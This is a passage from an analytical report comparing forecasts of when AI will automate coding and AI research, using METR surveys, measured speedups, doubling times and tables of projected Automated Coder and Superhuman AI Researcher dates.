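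The last row comes from Naam, who finds an even larger gap of 177 times at Google. Extrapolating the benchmark trend to September 2026 gives an 80% success rate on tasks that would take a person 26.7 hours. OpenAI's agents reach that rate on tasks that would take a person about 12 minutes. Even a gap this large delays the forecast by only two to three years if both task lengths double at the same rate. Naam disputes that they do, because the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October. If it keeps growing, the delay will not be a fixed number of years.

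The forecast date also depends on the time horizon required for an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo reports lowering this requirement from three years to one after seeing Claude Opus 4.6. At a four-month doubling time, that change brings the date forward by about six months. According to Kwa, the date is more sensitive to the setting that controls whether successive doublings get easier. Varying this setting within the range that seems reasonable can move the first Automated Coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

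### Twenty-four months of progress

The following calculation, which does not appear in any published forecast, illustrates how much the choice between speed and value can affect a forecast. The technical workers in METR's survey reported a median speedup of 3 when asked about speed, and between 1.4 and 2 when asked about value. Raising 3, 2 and 1.4 to the power 0.55, Greenblatt's exponent for labor, gives multipliers on algorithmic progress of 1.83, 1.46 and 1.20. Algorithmic work that would take 24 months without AI then takes about 13, 16 or 20 months, respectively.

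That assumes the speedup never changes, but faster progress produces better AI, which speeds up research further. Suppose the gain from AI, meaning the speedup minus 1, doubles with every 12 months' worth of progress. With a starting speedup of 3, each improvement arrives sooner than with a starting speedup of 1.4, so it also begins to accelerate research sooner.

Diminishing returns work against this. Ideas get harder to find as research progresses, but faster progress doesn't make staff and compute grow any faster. The table assumes that each year's worth of progress multiplies the effort needed by 1.6, and that growth in staff and compute multiplies the available effort by the same factor each calendar year.

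| Months needed for 24 months of progress | Starting speedup 3 | Starting speedup 2 | Starting speedup 1.4 | Slowest ÷ fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speedup | 13.1 | 16.4 | 19.9 | 1.5 |
| With feedback | 10.0 | 13.1 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| With diminishing returns | 15.7 | 18.5 | 21.2 | 1.3 |
| With both | 12.3 | 15.3 | 18.9 | 1.5 |

With these made-up rates, the two effects roughly cancel, and the work takes about 1.5 times as long with the lower speedup estimate as with the higher one. Stronger feedback would make that ratio larger. If the gain doubled with every 6 months' worth of progress and there were no diminishing returns, the work would take 7.6 months starting from a speedup of 3 and 14.1 months starting from a speedup of 1.4.

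The calculation covers only algorithmic progress. If a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, as Greenblatt guesses, the constant speedups shorten 24 months of overall progress to about 15, 18 and 21 months.

Over longer periods, the outcome depends on whether the feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) divides the feedback loop into three steps. More capable AI supplies more quality-adjusted research labor. More labor increases total research effort by an amount that depends on compute. More effort then produces more capable AI. Progress accelerates without extra compute only if the three steps together are strong enough, and today's speedup is evidence mainly about the first step.

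In earlier work at Forethought, Davidson and Houlden judged the strength of the loop mostly from how quickly AI has become more efficient at a given level of performance. The AI Futures Project instead looks at how quickly research taste improves.

### Starting from the speedup

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project preferred to forecast coding automation from the speedup itself. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) assume that the gain from AI coding help (the speedup minus 1) grows exponentially until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speedup of 2, a gain that doubles every 5 months, and a speedup of 20 for the Automated Coder. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

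The same formula shows how much the starting estimate matters. The second column keeps Kokotajlo's doubling time, and the third uses the 3.6 months the group derived from Anthropic's staff surveys.

| Coding speedup in August 2026 | Automated Coder, 5-month doubling | Automated Coder, 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 (new developers in METR's second trial) | Spring 2030 | April 2029 |
| 1.4 (lowest median for value in METR's survey) | December 2028 | April 2028 |
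| 2 (Kokotajlo's median) | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 3 (median for speed in METR's survey) | December 2027 | August 2027 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff survey) | September 2027 | June 2027 |

METR's survey wasn't limited to coding, so those two rows are only illustrative. Choosing value instead of speed moves the date by up to a year, and varying the starting point across its full range moves it by more than two and a half years.

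Halving the estimated gain delays the forecast by exactly one doubling time, no matter how large the gain was. If staff always report twice the true gain, their answers still give the right growth rate, and the forecast is only a few months too early. A bias that grows over time is worse because it also distorts the growth rate. As agents take on longer projects, people may do more Cadillac tasks, which are worth much less than the time they would take by hand. Reported speedups would then grow faster than the value of the work, and the forecast would use too short a doubling time.

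Three people who shared this model still disagreed widely. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. The gap was wider at the 90th percentile, which was April 2030 for Kokotajlo and October 2070 for Lifland. A disagreement about whether today's speedup is 2 or 1.4 can't explain a gap of four decades.

### What changed in November

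Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast dates earlier because METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. They attribute a multiplier of 1.7 to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a multiplier that high in November 2026 was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model, which was the most aggressive.

All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They define the Superhuman AI Researcher, like the Automated Coder, by a company's preference, in this case to rely on AI alone rather than on the best human researchers in the world without AI.

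| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match a multiplier of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in labor speedup per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the automation levels that Anthropic reports | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of their speedup | Mid-2028 |

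Lowering an estimate of past speedup can make the forecast earlier. The method based on the capabilities index gives December 2027 if staff's earlier reports of a speedup were accurate. It gives July if AI barely helped research a year ago, because AI's contribution must then have grown to its current level within that year. An analyst who discounts old surveys for poor quality but keeps the current estimate therefore gets a steeper trend.

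The full model's result usually assumes that AI's research taste already matched a median researcher's in September 2026. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, which is hard to reconcile with that assumption. The comparison is imperfect because METR's needs may be unusual and Anthropic's best internal models are stronger than public ones. But if AI's taste is lower than the model assumes, the February date is too early, even if the 1.7 figure is right.

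### Cotra and the critics

Cotra starts from a labor speedup of about 10, worked out backward from the same METR finding. If AI keeps improving and speeds up researchers more and more, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, by late 2027. Cotra's 2020 report, which used the human brain to estimate the compute needed for AGI, had a median of 2050. Cotra and Lifland and colleagues both depend heavily on METR's estimate, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation, and both forecasts are too early if that estimate is too high.

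Critics who cite Amdahl's law expect that the parts of research AI doesn't speed up will limit the gain. If AI helped only with coding and coding took half of researchers' time, even instant coding would give a labor speedup of 2. By Greenblatt's formulas, overall AI progress would then be at most 1.3 times as fast.

A multiplier of 1.7 requires a labor speedup of about 3.7 under the same formulas. Under Amdahl's law, that is possible only if AI already speeds up tasks that used to take at least 73% of researchers' time. Someone who thinks AI helps with just half the work has to reject METR's estimate, the share of it attributed to AI, or Greenblatt's exponent. Better data from inside AI companies could settle this part of the dispute, since it is about the present speedup.

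A separate dispute is whether limited experiment compute will stop the acceleration later. Davidson thinks a doubling of progress rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but that compute could still become the limit soon afterward. According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic. Davidson counts that as evidence against a limit. He now expects full automation of AI research much sooner than before, but has become only moderately more confident of an intelligence explosion.

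How accurate earlier forecasts look also depends on the measure. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures had reached about 65% of the pace in AI 2027, an estimate they later revised to 75%. By November, the group thought AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. Naam looks at real work inside companies and finds that the scenario overstates the length of task AI can complete by a factor of more than 100.

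Two forecasts could agree on today's speedup and the date of full automation but still disagree about how fast AI would progress afterward. Greenblatt's median guess is that the first year after full automation would bring about five years of AI progress at the earlier pace. In the AI 2027 forecast, the nine months after the superhuman researcher arrives cover work that would take human researchers more than a century with fixed compute. The units differ slightly because Greenblatt's years include growth in compute, but most of the gap comes from assumptions about how useful superhuman research skill is and how quickly ideas run out, which measurements of present-day workers can do little to test.
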